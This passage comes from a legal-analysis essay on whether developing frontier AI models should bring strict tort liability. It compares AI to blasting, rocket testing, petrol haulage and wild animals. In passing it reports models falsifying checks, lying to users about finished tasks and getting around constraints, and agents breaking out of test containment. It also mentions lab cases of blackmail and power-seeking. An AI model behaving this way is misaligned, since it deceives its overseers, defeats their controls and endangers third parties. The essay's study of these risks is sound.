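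Henson applies all six factors to software that hospitals use to select patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. Because Black patients had less access to care and had historically spent less on it, the software passed over many who were sicker than the White patients it selected. Researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer discovered this and told the manufacturer, which found the same pattern in its own data on 3,695,943 patients. Having the software predict health as well as cost reduced the bias by 84 percent.

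Henson views the remaining 16 percent as harm that reasonable care may be unable to eliminate. She says that doctors cannot inspect the training data and that correcting one bias may introduce another. On the degree of risk, she notes that hospitals and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million Americans a year, and estimates that the remaining bias might harm almost four million Black patients. On the gravity of the harm, she calculates that the original software may have adversely affected 1,750 of the 6,079 Black patients in the study. If a tenth of them died, and each death cost half the Consumer Product Safety Commission's $8.7 million estimate of the value of a life, the loss would be about $761 million.

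These estimates are unreliable. Henson reaches four million by taking 16 percent of all the Black patients assessed, but the 16 percent is a share of the original bias, not of the patients. The figure of 1,750 comes from the study's finding that, without bias, the Black share of selected patients would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That finding describes the make-up of the selected group, not the proportion of Black patients who missed out. The death rate is an assumption.

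The 84 percent improvement can also be used against the argument for strict liability. A judge who followed Posner would notice that changing what the software predicted removed most of the problem, and would ask why the manufacturer had not checked for it. One attempted repair also does not show how much bias would remain after every reasonable effort. The example looks more like the basis for a promising negligence claim than evidence of an abnormally dangerous activity.

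Henson would give courts an additional factor to weigh for tools whose harms nobody can predict, the inability to foresee harm even with reasonable care. This factor would help the case for strict liability under a revised Second Restatement but could hurt it under the Third, which requires the risk to be foreseeable. Ramakrishnan also thinks developers will struggle to foresee how people might misuse a general-purpose model, but treats this as a reason against strict liability because such risks are hard to insure.

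A plaintiff can avoid much of this problem by describing the harm in general terms. A developer can foresee that someone might use a capable model for a cyberattack, even if it cannot predict which trick will defeat its safeguards. In 2023, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. It would be hard for them to argue in court that they had not foreseen serious harm.

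### What developers disclosed in 2026

Evidence that a model is dangerous does not necessarily show that it remains dangerous when its developer takes reasonable care. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it acknowledged that, without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. It therefore had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some topics. The admission, which Ramakrishnan quotes, is strong evidence of danger without care but almost no evidence of the risk that remains with it, and Anthropic could cite the same safeguards to show that care works. The same is true of the programme OpenAI announced in February 2026, under which people who want to use its models for high-risk cybersecurity work can verify their identity.

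However, Ramakrishnan cites research showing that safeguards trained into a model may weaken over a long interaction with a user. If this happens to a hosted model whose developer used the best known methods and watched for abuse, the danger remains despite the developer's care. But if the developer ignored a known weakness or failed to monitor accounts, the danger comes from carelessness.

The problem is greater with open weights, because a developer cannot prevent people from removing the safeguards after publication, however careful it is. A court would therefore have to decide whether keeping the weights private was a reasonable precaution. A plaintiff would also have difficulty showing that the risk remains even when "all actors" use reasonable care, since the danger comes from people who remove the safeguards on purpose.

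METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 and covering February and March, provides some of the most useful evidence on models that misbehave without a malicious user. According to the passage Ramakrishnan quotes, AI companies answering METR's questionnaire reported models that got around constraints, falsified checks on their own work, lied to users about having finished tasks and took reckless measures to complete difficult ones. METR inferred that training had encouraged this behavior, for example by rewarding a model when it exploited flaws in an automated grader.

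These reports come closer to showing that danger remains despite care, because the companies had strong commercial reasons to want honest and reliable models. But a plaintiff's expert might argue that a grader that rewards cheating is badly designed, which would be a failure of care. A list of the ways models misbehave also doesn't show how often they do so, or how often anyone gets hurt.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepted that very complex training tasks might directly encourage a model to seek power, and said it did not currently use the extremely long or real-world tasks most likely to have that effect. Anthropic was thus treating the choice of training tasks as a precaution. If a competitor used the riskier tasks and its model caused harm, a court might well find the competitor negligent.

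Laboratory experiments have produced more alarming behaviour, including blackmail and attempts to cause a death in simulated settings. Ramakrishnan calls these toy experiments and notes that researchers dispute their significance. The experiments show that a model can behave this way under conditions designed to elicit it, but they do not establish a highly significant risk in ordinary careful use. The July 2026 break-in was real, but OpenAI had left safeguards off, so it is poor evidence of what would happen with them on.

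None of this evidence measures how often a carefully safeguarded model causes serious injury, which a judge would most want to know.

### A small chance of a very large harm

Blasting causes damage fairly often, and most of it is modest. In New York, *Spano v. Perini* (1969) made blasters strictly liable for damage from concussion as well as from flying debris. The contractors in that case had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage, and the trial court awarded about $4,700 for the building and a car. The harm feared from frontier models may never happen, but it could kill a great many people.

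In *Indiana Harbor Belt*, Posner defined the expected cost of an accident as its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose one blasting job in ten causes $50,000 of damage even though the crew is careful. The expected cost is $5,000 a job. Now suppose a carefully safeguarded model could contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people. At $8.7 million a life, the harm would be $8.7 billion, and the expected cost would depend heavily on how likely such an attack is. The one-in-ten probability for blasting is invented, and courts do not calculate damages for death this way.

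| Activity | Chance of the harm despite care | Size of the harm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blasting job | 1 in 10 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| One model release | 1 in 100,000 | $8.7 billion | $87,000 |
| One model release | 1 in 1 million | $8.7 billion | $8,700 |
| One model release | 1 in 10 million | $8.7 billion | $870 |

The release is worse than the blasting job if the chance of disaster is greater than about 1 in 1.7 million. No test of a new model could reliably distinguish a chance of 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million, and there have been no disasters of this size from which to estimate the rate.

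The relevant probability of harm is the increase caused by a particular release. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Once attackers have an equally capable alternative, another release adds less danger and may help defenders. Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to become less attractive as such models spread.

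Neither Restatement requires judges to multiply probability by harm. The trial judge in *Indiana Harbor Belt* let the severity of a possible spill make up for its low probability, and the drafters' treatment of atomic energy suggests that this is sometimes legitimate. Posner wanted some reason to believe that the probability was more than negligible even when people were careful.

When nobody knows how likely harm is despite reasonable care, the plaintiff usually loses. Posner ruled against the switching line because it had not shown that careful shipment was still hazardous. vLex's *Section 16.35 Reasonable Care Would Have Removed the Danger* (2016) reports that in *Marmo v. IBP* (2005), a federal judge in Nebraska was willing to assume that a plant's emissions were as high as the plaintiff claimed, but found nothing in the record showing that due care could not reduce or safely manage them.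 Uncertainty about AI would therefore tend to favor developers, even though they know far more about their models than any plaintiff does.

A plaintiff might overcome this with expert evidence. Posner treated abnormal danger as a question of law, which judges often decide from published research rather than witnesses. But he accepted that a court could hold an evidentiary hearing if it could not otherwise determine the critical facts with reasonable accuracy. He knew of no reported case of a court doing so. At such a hearing, a developer's engineers might have to explain under oath how often they expected their safeguards to fail.

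## Common usage, place and value to the community

A plaintiff who proves that frontier models remain dangerous despite careful work can still lose if the court finds that developing them is too common for strict liability. How much common usage matters depends on which Restatement the state's courts follow. Boston found that it rarely decided cases under the Second Restatement; under the Third, common usage alone defeats a claim.

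Some judges would give usage, place and value more weight even under the Second Restatement. According to LexPlug's *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co*, a concurring judge in that Washington case about escaped gas argued that a high risk of great harm that care cannot eliminate is not enough for strict liability, and that at least one of these three factors must also favor it.

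### Why drivers are exempt and blasters are not

Under comment j of the Third Restatement, an activity is common if "a large fraction of the people in the community" carry it on. Shavell (2018) notes in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that the comment gives driving as an example. Blasting is uncommon because few people do it.

Simons quotes the drafters' reasons from a 2005 version of the comment. Drivers create risks that "are imposed by the many on each other", whereas a blaster's neighbours do not expose the blaster to a similar risk. A common activity is also likely to benefit most of the community. Once an activity has "moved beyond its initial stages", people worry less about whether anyone should do it at all.

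The point about mutual risk explains collisions between cars better than it explains injuries to pedestrians, who pose little danger to drivers. Shavell would abolish the requirement. If one person's dangerous activity justifies strict liability, he argues, the same activity carried on by many people justifies it too, yet their numbers exempt them. He believes that the First Restatement's advisers invented the requirement, perhaps to keep strict liability within bounds, and he finds no equivalent abroad. (Lord Moulton's 1913 exclusion of ordinary uses of land looks fairly close to one.)

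Courts have readily found activities common. Negligence law generally governs hunting accidents, though only about 17.7 million Americans, roughly one in eighteen, hunted with firearms in 2015. The Third Restatement's notes list operating a dam among the activities that courts have called common, though very few people do it. Courts have also chosen narrow groups for comparison. Boston describes a Pennsylvania decision that storing a highly toxic pesticide was common, based on testimony that farmers used it on four million of the 36 million acres they treated with any pesticide. The Kansas Supreme Court found gas wells common in the Hugoton Gas Field. An AI developer would therefore have some precedent for asking a judge to compare it with other technology companies rather than with the general public.

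### A few developers and a billion users

Ramakrishnan writes that a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop frontier AI. If a court counts the people who carry on the activity, Weil is clearly right that training a frontier model is uncommon. But a developer would ask the court to count the more than a billion people who use AI.

Comment j gives the developer a good argument, because an activity that only one company carries on can still be common if it is "pervasive within the community". Shavell explains that this could cover a company that supplies electricity or natural gas, because its wires or pipes run everywhere. Weil calls frontier AI uncommon because it requires enormous computing power, but that doesn't rebut this argument, since power grids and gas networks are also enormously expensive, which is partly why so few companies run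 them.

Electricity has equipment in every street and customers in every house, so a judge deciding a case about a power company need not choose which of them makes it pervasive. A hosted model has customers everywhere, but its equipment sits in a limited number of data centres. The drafters' point about shared benefits favors counting the customers. Their point about mutual risk does not, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe does not expose hospital patients to anything like the danger of a cyberattack.

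Courts have disagreed about whom to count when deciding whether fireworks displays are common. In *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp* (1991), a shell went astray at a public display and injured spectators. The Supreme Court of Washington held the fireworks company strictly liable and found displays uncommon, because few people set them off and anyone who wants to must get a licence. A dissenting judge thought the majority had misread the common-usage factor. In 1998 an Illinois appeals court instead counted the many people who watch displays and the many towns that put them on.

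Maryland's highest court also counted spectators toward common usage in *Toms v. Calvary Assembly of God* (2016), reprinted in CALI's *Distinguishing Strict Liability from Negligence (Socratic Script)*. Fireworks at a church event, about 250 shells in fifteen minutes, allegedly startled a dairy farmer's herd into a stampede, and four cows died. The court defined common usage to include "the spectators who partake in the fireworks display" because a display almost by definition needs an audience. It limited this definition to the case before it, and the other five factors also weighed against the farmer.

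Counting an audience's enjoyment as value to the community can produce odd results. It counted against Toms, who had not gone to watch the fireworks, while the people who recovered in *Klein* were spectators. If courts treat AI as Maryland treated fireworks, the families of patients killed in a cyberattack could lose partly because many other people find chatbots useful.

A court can also judge common usage separately for each stage of a business. In *McLane v. Northwest Natural Gas* (1970), Oregon's supreme court held that storing large amounts of natural gas in a populated area was abnormally dangerous. The company cited decisions refusing strict liability for gas that had leaked from mains, pipes and meters. The court replied that those decisions did not cover storage, because distributing gas to streets and houses was a matter of common usage. A court could similarly hold that training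 or testing a frontier model is uncommon even though answering customers' requests is common.

This approach would help the plaintiff most in the internal-testing case, where the agents were not serving customers when they broke out. The hosted-model case is much closer to gas distribution, and the developer would have a strong chance of winning on common usage alone in a state that follows the Third Restatement. The open-weights case falls between these two. Few companies publish the weights of a frontier model, but many people may download and run them, so the answer again depends on whom the court counts.

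### When more developers catch up

Ramakrishnan argues that as more developers, including foreign ones, learn to build models with highly dangerous capabilities, plaintiffs will find it harder to use this part of the test to show that such development is abnormally dangerous. Weil allows for this possibility, since he calls frontier training and deployment uncommon "at least with current technology".

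The First Restatement listed aviation as an example of an ultrahazardous activity. By the time of the Third, according to Simons, the drafters conceded that flying was neither uncommon nor highly risky when everyone took care, though they left open whether airlines should be strictly liable for damage on the ground. Hardly anybody flies an airliner, so the activity that had become common was travelling in one. The drafters also thought careful flying was safe, so common usage was not the only thing that had changed.

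One reply to Ramakrishnan is that the frontier can never become crowded, because by definition only a few companies will ever be at it. This reply works only while the leaders' models pose some serious danger that other models don't, since being ahead of competitors is not dangerous in itself. Suppose that two companies can now train a model capable of attacking a hospital network without human help, and that in five years several hundred can. The leading companies will still be few, but hundreds of others will be creating the same danger.

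Ramakrishnan's prediction also has a weakness, because several hundred developers would still not be a large fraction of any community. Blasting has many contractors and is still not common. If courts count the people who carry on the activity, ordinary businesses and individuals would have to take it up in large numbers. That is easier to imagine for running and modifying published models than for the largest training runs, which most people cannot afford. His argument is therefore stronger against a claim about using or releasing a model than against one about training it.

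A court would also have to decide when to measure common usage. A model might be exceptional when its developer publishes the weights and ordinary two years later, when a stranger uses it to attack a hospital. The date of publication seems fairer, because the developer made its decision then and could not reverse it.

Shavell's objection would matter more if dangerous models spread, because accidents and attacks might increase just as the models became too common to qualify for strict liability.

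### Where the activity takes place

The Second Restatement's place factor works well for activities that are dangerous only because of what is nearby. In *Yommer v. McKenzie* (1969), a petrol station's underground tank contaminated the well of the family next door. Maryland's highest court said that petrol stations generally pose no particular danger, but that a large tank was inappropriate beside a family's only source of drinking water. It held the owners strictly liable and called place perhaps the most crucial factor in the case.

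Moving an AI developer's servers would not have the same effect as moving the tank. A model running in Virginia can reach the same hospital network as one in Oregon, and someone who downloads published weights can run them almost anywhere. The place factor fits AI no better than it fitted nuclear fission. A judge could give it no weight, which would have much the same result as Henson's proposal to remove it for AI.

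A suitable site does not necessarily protect a defendant, either. Boston describes a Florida case about a company that kept billions of gallons of phosphate slime, a mixture of water and mining waste, behind earthen walls. The court accepted that the company had chosen suitable land, but imposed strict liability because of the scale of the danger. The walls could break despite the best of care, and the slime had done damage far beyond the mining area, almost to the mouth of a river. On this reasoning, an AI developer would gain little from showing that its data centre stood in an industrial park.

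A plaintiff might instead argue that the relevant place is a position on a network. Using internet-connected computers to test agents that can attack other systems would then resemble putting the tank beside the well. This adapts the factor sensibly, but it could hurt the plaintiff under another part of the legal test, because isolating the network looks like a precaution that reasonable care would include.

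Besides identifying the right place, a plaintiff in Maryland must show that the defendant owns or controls the land and that the dangerous act relates to owning or occupying it, according to earlier rulings repeated in *Toms*, as reprinted by CALI. The court had relied on this limit when it refused to apply strict liability to making and marketing handguns, because the danger of guns in crime had nothing to do with land. The hosted-model and open-weights cases would probably fail for the same reason. In the internal-testing case, a plaintiff could at least point to the building where the developer ran the agents.

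### Valuable to whom

Courts usually assert an activity's value to the community without measuring it. Boston quotes a federal judge in Kansas who rejected strict liability for contamination from solvents used on aircraft parts. The judge called the company's manufacturing "indispensable to the economy of Wichita", where aviation employed tens of thousands of people. Boston doubts that value to the community ever decides a case, and some courts have largely disregarded it. Alaska's supreme court limited the factor to places where the dangerous activity is the community's main economic activity. An appeals court in Connecticut held that an explosives manufacturer's experiments with a highly explosive chemical were ultrahazardous, even though the court had no facts about the experiments' value.

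An AI developer could make a much broader claim than the Wichita manufacturer. Ramakrishnan considers frontier models a general-purpose technology like computers or the internet, and thinks they are especially likely to benefit people who don't pay for them. If a judge weighs the value of AI as a whole against the danger, the developer will win unless the danger is extraordinary.

But Ramakrishnan warns against judging the value of AI too generally. Models that diagnose disease are probably beneficial, he says, even if fully autonomous agents turn out not to be. A judge following this advice would look at the particular activity that caused the harm. Internal testing of cyberattacks provides no service to outsiders, though it may reveal a dangerous ability before release. Publishing weights allows independent safety research and may weaken the largest companies' market power. A hosted service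 has obvious value to its customers, but a judge could ask how much of that value depends on the abilities that made the attack possible.

The word "community" is also hard to apply to frontier AI. The coal and oil industries that Prosser had in mind supported the communities they endangered, but patients harmed by an AI-assisted attack on a hospital may live thousands of miles from the model's developer and never have used the model.

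The Third Restatement's drafters dropped value to the community as a factor because they thought an activity's value mattered mainly in negligence. Simons shows, however, that their explanation of common usage keeps part of the idea by referring to widely shared benefits. He distinguishes how much an activity is worth from how many people benefit from it. The drafters' explanation would cover a model that saved a billion people a few minutes a week, but not one that designed a cure for a rare disease, because the cure would be immensely valuable to only a few patients.

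Simons also points out that the idea of a shared benefit is easy to expand. Blasting may eventually benefit everyone by making goods and services cheaper, but blasters are still strictly liable. A developer would therefore need to show that the public benefits more directly from its model than from blasting.

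## Blasting, wild animals and rocket testing as comparisons

Judges usually classify a new activity by looking for the decided case it most resembles. Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. A developer's lawyer would instead compare it to steam boilers, water mains and aircraft, for which courts have often refused strict liability. How well each comparison fits depends a good deal on which of the three AI cases the court is deciding.

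### Dynamite in Brooklyn

For decades, New York treated two kinds of blasting damage differently. A contractor was liable without proof of fault if the explosion threw rock onto a neighbour's property. If the explosion only shook the ground or air, an 1893 decision required the neighbour to prove negligence, even though the same charge could cause both kinds of damage.

Ann Spano sued the contractors on a tunnel project, claiming that their blasting had wrecked her Brooklyn garage in November 1962. She and the owner of a car inside it won at trial without trying to prove that the contractors had been careless. They then lost two appeals because an 1893 decision required that proof in cases like theirs, but New York's highest court overruled the decision.

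The 1893 court had worried that liability would discourage people from building. In *Spano v. Perini Corp*, Chief Judge Fuld (1969) replied that the question was whether the blaster or the neighbour should bear the cost of the damage, not whether the blasting should stop. New York courts had already begun to let juries infer negligence from extensive damage, but a contractor could still escape liability by showing that it had taken care. Fuld rejected this defence because blasting carried a substantial risk however carefully it was done. Spano still had to prove that the blasting caused the damage. The contractors' expert blamed poor maintenance, so the court sent the case back for a lower court to weigh that evidence.

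Fuld's point about cost answers the objection that strict liability would outlaw frontier AI. His refusal to distinguish debris from shock waves may also help AI plaintiffs. If it doesn't matter how harm reaches the victim, a command sent over a network to a hospital's machines can count as much as a stone thrown by a blast, as long as somebody is physically hurt.

The comparison with blasting is weaker on how the harm comes about. A blaster releases destructive force on purpose, and the same shock that breaks the contractor's rock cracks the neighbour's wall. Harm is not a regular by-product of running a frontier model. Most requests harm nobody, and in the hospital cases a criminal has to direct the model at the victims.

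The Third Restatement gives weight to this feature in describing blasting as causing harm almost on its own. It uses similar reasoning about straying livestock. A farmer is strictly liable if his cow damages a neighbour's land, but not if it wanders onto a highway and a car hits it, because the driver's conduct also contributed to the accident. Simons considers the argument hard to defend, since most accidents need two activities and a blast damages nothing unless somebody has built nearby. He is right as a matter of logic, but a criminal who attacks a hospital contributes far more to the harm than someone who owns a garage near a tunnel, and most judges would probably see the difference.

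### A rocket motor and a muddy well

The closest precedent for testing a frontier model is a rocket test in southern California. Raymond Smith and his co-owners were turning about 160 acres near Beaumont into a boys' camp. The land had a well that produced excellent water. Lockheed Propulsion acquired about 9,100 acres around them to test rocket motors. It also tried to buy their land, and its lawyer told them, "We have to have your land before we can test." They did not sell, and Lockheed went ahead with the test over their objections, promising to take care of any damage.

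On May 12, 1962, Lockheed fired a solid-fuel rocket motor, reputedly the largest tested until then. The motor stood nose-down on a concrete base about a mile and a half from the boundary of a neighboring ranch and burned for 132 seconds. Eighty minutes later, the ranch's well water turned muddy. A contractor found that the well's casing had sheared 95 feet down, and a replacement well never gave reliable drinking water. An appraiser valued the ranch at $206,000 with its water supply and $60,000 without it.

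The trial judge ended the case before it reached the jury. On appeal, Justice Tamura (1967), in *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion Co*, agreed that the evidence did not show negligence. The owners' expert thought that a heavier test stand would have reduced the vibration, but nobody had shown that prudent engineers would have built one. Jurors could not supply a standard from their own experience, because they had none of rocket testing. Nor could they infer carelessness from the damage, since no history of similar accidents suggested that carelessness usually caused them. Someone suing over a new kind of AI test could run into all of these problems. (The owners got another chance to prove negligence because the trial judge had excluded some of their expert's evidence.)

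Tamura then held, in one paragraph, that the test was ultrahazardous under the First Restatement, which California courts had apparently accepted. He reasoned that the motor was the largest yet tested and that such tests were uncommon. Lockheed had bought so much land, and said it needed the ranch too, that it must have recognised a risk that due care would not remove. It was also working for profit and could pass the loss on to the public more easily than its neighbours could bear it. The ruling gave the owners a new trial, where they would still have to persuade a jury that the test had broken the well.

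The inference from the land purchase is questionable because buying a buffer is a precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer that isolates its test machines and publishes a frank risk report would supply evidence against itself, while a reckless competitor would not. A judge who followed Posner's approach in *Indiana Harbor Belt* would instead ask whether a large enough buffer would have protected the well.

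*Smith* is still valuable to AI plaintiffs because Tamura did not ask for accident statistics, which could hardly have existed for the largest motor of its kind. Posner held a lack of evidence about residual risk against the plaintiff, but Tamura accepted the novelty of the test and the company's own behaviour in place of such evidence.

New Jersey's supreme court had already reached a similar result in a case about engine tests for the X-15, an experimental supersonic aircraft. From 1958, Reaction Motors tested the engines at two stands, about 3,500 and 6,800 feet from the centre of the village of Lake Telemark. Residents complained of shaking beds and falling plaster, and some testified that they watched cracks open during the tests. The trial judge dismissed their negligence claims, but the jury awarded $25,605 for repairs and $75,000 in punitive damages.

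In *Berg v. Reaction Motors Division* (1962), Justice Jacobs upheld the compensatory award and reversed the punitive one. He was willing to assume that the company had been very careful and that its work had great public value, but wrote that an ultrahazardous activity should "pay its own way" when it damages other people's property. He found no basis for punishment because the company had commissioned studies of vibration and sound, met the residents repeatedly and tried to develop a noise suppressor.

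The opinion is in one respect less clear authority than *Smith*, because the jury had considered nuisance and Jacobs thought it didn't matter what the liability was called. He also relied on the fact that Reaction Motors had kept testing after its neighbours complained. A developer that kept running the same agents after learning that they had broken into other companies would be in a similar position, though the first break-in looks more like *Smith*.

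The internal-testing case resembles these decisions because a company tries out a powerful new machine for its own purposes, on its own premises, before the public gets any use from it. Tamura accepted that blasting in an isolated area might escape strict liability. Lockheed argued that its site was remote, but its land bordered the ranch on three sides, and it knew the ranch was at risk. A developer whose agents can reach the internet would have more trouble claiming to be isolated.

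The rocket motors, however, worked as intended, and vibration was an unavoidable result of their thrust. The AI agents had to escape an environment meant to contain them. The comparison is therefore strong only if agents that capable could escape any isolation a reasonable developer would use. The kind of loss may also matter, because the rocket tests damaged a well and houses rather than data.

Neither decision gives much help to the hospital families. Nobody outside Lockheed or Reaction Motors had fired the motors.

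### Petrol on the road below

On the evening of November 22, 1967, 17-year-old Carol House was driving home from an after-school job in Olympia, Washington. A trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of petrol had come loose from a truck on a motorway ramp, broken through a fence and landed upside down on the street below. Her car ignited the spilled petrol, and she died in the fire.

Nobody could establish why the trailer had separated. The haulage company produced evidence that it serviced the equipment regularly, that the coupling was a standard type and that no inspection could have predicted the stress that broke the springs. The jury found for the company.

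Washington's supreme court reversed the verdict in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972). Justice Hale held that the jury could have inferred negligence from the accident itself, but he considered strict liability a stronger basis. He reasoned that petrol in such quantities was extraordinarily dangerous on a public road, and that an explosion would probably destroy the evidence of what had gone wrong. He left only the amount of damages for a new trial.

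Hale listed the Second Restatement's six factors and said that hauling petrol satisfied them, but he did not explain why hauling petrol was uncommon. This omission would matter more in a state that follows the Third Restatement.

His argument about evidence has also drawn criticism. The Third Restatement's drafters thought that letting juries infer negligence already dealt with much of the problem. Simons agrees that the argument is weak. He says that if the aim is to make negligence law work properly, a court can shift the burden of proof to the defendant. Strict liability instead excludes the defendant's evidence of care.

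Computer intrusions often leave more evidence than fires do, and the July 2026 break-in left a detailed record. So in the internal-testing and hosted-model cases, the plaintiff's difficulty is getting records from the developer. The open-weights case looks more like *Siegler*, because the stranger may have wiped the rented computers. But the lost evidence would show what the stranger did, while the fire in *Siegler* destroyed evidence about the defendant's own equipment.

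The judges also differed over outside interference. Hale counted third parties' negligence among the dangers that a careful haulier could not remove, which helps the hospital families' case. Justice Rosellini agreed with the result but thought the rule should apply only when the petrol escaped without the apparent intervention of an outside force. He would not have held the owner strictly liable if a careless driver had hit the truck. A criminal who deliberately gets past a model's safeguards would be an even clearer example of an outside force.

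Rosellini added that a haulier can spread the loss among the customers who benefit from its deliveries. The developer of a hosted model can do the same by raising its prices. A developer that gives away a model's weights has no buyers of that model to charge, although it may have other income.

### A tiger, a dog or an employee

Weil's tiger example falls under a separate rule. Section 22 of the Third Restatement, as reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School, makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm it causes. A wild animal is one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to cause personal injury unless restrained.

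Liability for wild animals depends on the kind of animal, so the keeper of a bear is liable if it mauls someone, however gentle it had seemed. The victim does not have to prove that bears remain dangerous when kept with reasonable care. A similar rule for AI would remove the requirement that is hardest for plaintiffs to meet under section 20, which is to show a serious risk that remains despite reasonable care.

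Strict liability would not cover every kind of harm. Simons quotes the Second Restatement's example of an escaped bear that goes to sleep on a dark road. If a careful motorist runs into it, the keeper is not strictly liable, because sleeping in the road is not what makes bears dangerous. The Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), a chapter of the state's jury instructions, similarly requires the injury to come from a dangerous propensity that is characteristic of the animal or that its keeper has reason to know about. Under this condition, strict liability could cover an AI agent's break-in to a hospital's network but not its bad tax advice.

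Section 22 covers only animals, so a court would have to apply its reasoning by analogy and decide what category an AI agent belongs to. Software in general is unlikely to injure anyone. Frontier agents that can attack networks are a more plausible category, but the plaintiff would need evidence that such agents, if unrestrained, are likely to cause personal injury. No one has reported any personal injury from the July 2026 break-in.

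The law of animals offers limited guidance on how narrowly to draw a category. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, a case about a ram, Chief Judge Siddoway (2015) quoted the drafters' suggestion that courts might one day consider particular genders of a species that are unusually dangerous. *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal*, a California jury instruction published by Justia, notes that courts have apparently not settled whether a judge or a jury decides if an animal is wild.

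Under section 23, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knows, or has reason to know, that the dog has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and only if the harm comes from those tendencies. The keeper's knowledge is also critical under England's Animals Act 1971 for species that are not dangerous, according to an Oxford University Press teaching text. Simons reports that statutes in about half of American jurisdictions go further and hold owners strictly liable for bites even by dogs with no known dangerous tendencies.

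This rule fits the way developers learn about their models. A new model is like a dog not known to be dangerous until a test shows that it will attack outside systems to complete a task. The developer then knows about the danger. A rule based on knowledge might lead developers to test less, but they have less incentive to do so because the rule also covers dangers they have "reason to know" about.

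The word "abnormal" is harder to apply. AI companies told METR about several models that got around their constraints. If most frontier models do this, the tendency is normal for their category, and the rule would not apply. The Second Restatement treated bulls and stallions this way. They are more dangerous than other cattle and horses, but keeping them is a customary part of farming. A plaintiff in an AI case would therefore want a broad category, such as all software, to show that the model's tendencies are abnormal under section 23. But the plaintiff would want a narrow category, such as agents that attack networks, to show that the whole category is dangerous under section 22.

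An employee is the most natural comparison for an agent that carries out assigned work. But vicarious liability requires a tort by the employee, so a court would first have to decide what counts as unreasonable behavior by an AI agent. It would also have to decide whether breaking into another company fell within the agent's assigned work. In the hospital cases, the agent is following an attacker's instructions, which makes the attacker look more like the employer.

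The dog with a known vice fits the internal-testing case best of the three, because models differ greatly in what they can do and testing reveals those differences. The tiger rule treats every member of a category alike, so it would fit better if researchers found that all models above some level of ability were likely to injure people whenever safeguards failed.

Both animal rules apply only to someone who owns or keeps the animal. The developer of a hosted model keeps it in a fairly literal sense. Once the weights are public, however, a stranger who uses a copy to attack a hospital is the one who possesses that copy. The developer is then closer to a breeder who gave away cubs, and section 22 places liability on owners and possessors, not on breeders as such.

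### Boilers, water mains and aircraft

New York refused to impose strict liability for the boiler explosion in Harvey Losee's case in 1873, partly because everyone was supposed to gain from industry. Fuld and Jacobs rejected that kind of argument almost a century later. They thought an activity's usefulness was a reason to let it continue, but not a reason to make a neighbour pay for the damage.

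Courts that later refused to impose strict liability had better reasons. In 1971 Washington's supreme court refused to impose it for a burst underground water main that had damaged a telephone company's wires, because the system had never failed before, such mains were commonly used for fire protection, and underground was the right place for them. Hale distinguished that case in *Siegler*, contrasting quiet pipes with thousands of gallons of petrol moving at motorway speed. Electricity supply can claim exemption under the Third Restatement for a different reason, which is that its wires are pervasive.

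Aircraft are a harder case. The Third Restatement no longer treats flying as abnormally dangerous but leaves liability for damage on the ground undecided. Simons attributes the drafters' hesitation to the passive position of the victim, whom a dissenting judge in *Crosby* described as a "wholly innocent, inactive homeowner". Some jurisdictions still hold airlines strictly liable for ground damage, while injured passengers have to prove negligence.

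The most useful distinction is between activities that do damage while working as intended, such as blasting and rocket testing, and those that do damage only when something fails, such as operating boilers, water mains and aircraft. Neither severity nor novelty separates the two groups. A falling airliner can kill far more people than a tunnel contractor's dynamite, and blasting has been subject to strict liability since the nineteenth century.

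Courts have made exceptions for failures that release something destructive in itself, such as petrol. Fuld cited an earlier New York decision that imposed strict liability when a store of gunpowder exploded by accident, and Tamura cited a California case about cyanide gas that escaped from a building during fumigation. But a boiler explosion is destructive too, so this does not explain every decision. The judges in *Losee* probably ruled as they did because of their enthusiasm for industry.

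The internal-testing case involves a failure of containment, and the hosted-model case involves a failure of safeguards. In both, the plaintiff would therefore do best to compare the model to petrol or gunpowder and show that its abilities are so destructive that any failure is likely to cause serious harm. Publishing weights involves no failure by the developer's own standards, but the harm still depends on what a stranger does with them.

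A judge who accepted the petrol comparison today might later regret it. Henson likens AI to early nuclear energy, whose creators also acknowledged enormous dangers they did not fully understand. Weil points out that nuclear power has since proved much safer than coal or gas, though he does not think anyone yet knows how to make frontier AI comparably safe. Aviation shows that a classification can change as a safety record builds up. Frontier models do not yet have such a record. *Smith* is the best precedent for imposing strict liability without one, but it applies to little beyond testing.

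| Comparison | Deciding feature | Internal-testing case | Hosted-model case | Open-weights case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blasting | Does damage even when it goes to plan | Partial: containment had to fail | Weak: a criminal directs the harm | Weak: a criminal directs the harm |
| Rocket testing | New and powerful, tested for the company's own purposes | Strong, except for the kind of loss | Weak: customers already use the model | Weak: a stranger runs the model |
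| Petrol haulage | Very destructive if it escapes; evidence often lost | Partial: records survive | Weak if outside interference counts | Weak if outside interference counts |
| Wild animal | Dangerous category; someone owns or keeps it | Partial: category unproven | Partial: kept, but an attacker directs it | Weak: developer no longer keeps the copy |
| Dog with a known vice | Owner knows of an abnormal tendency | Fairly strong once tests reveal it | Weak: the attacker chooses the target | Weak: the stranger has the copy |
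| Employee | Commits a tort in the course of work | Partial: unclear what counts as a tort | Weak: works for the attacker | Weak: works for the attacker |
| Boilers, water mains, aircraft | Widely useful; harm follows a failure | Partial: a failure, but no public use yet | Strong | Partial: wide use, but no failure by the developer |

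## Which activity would be covered

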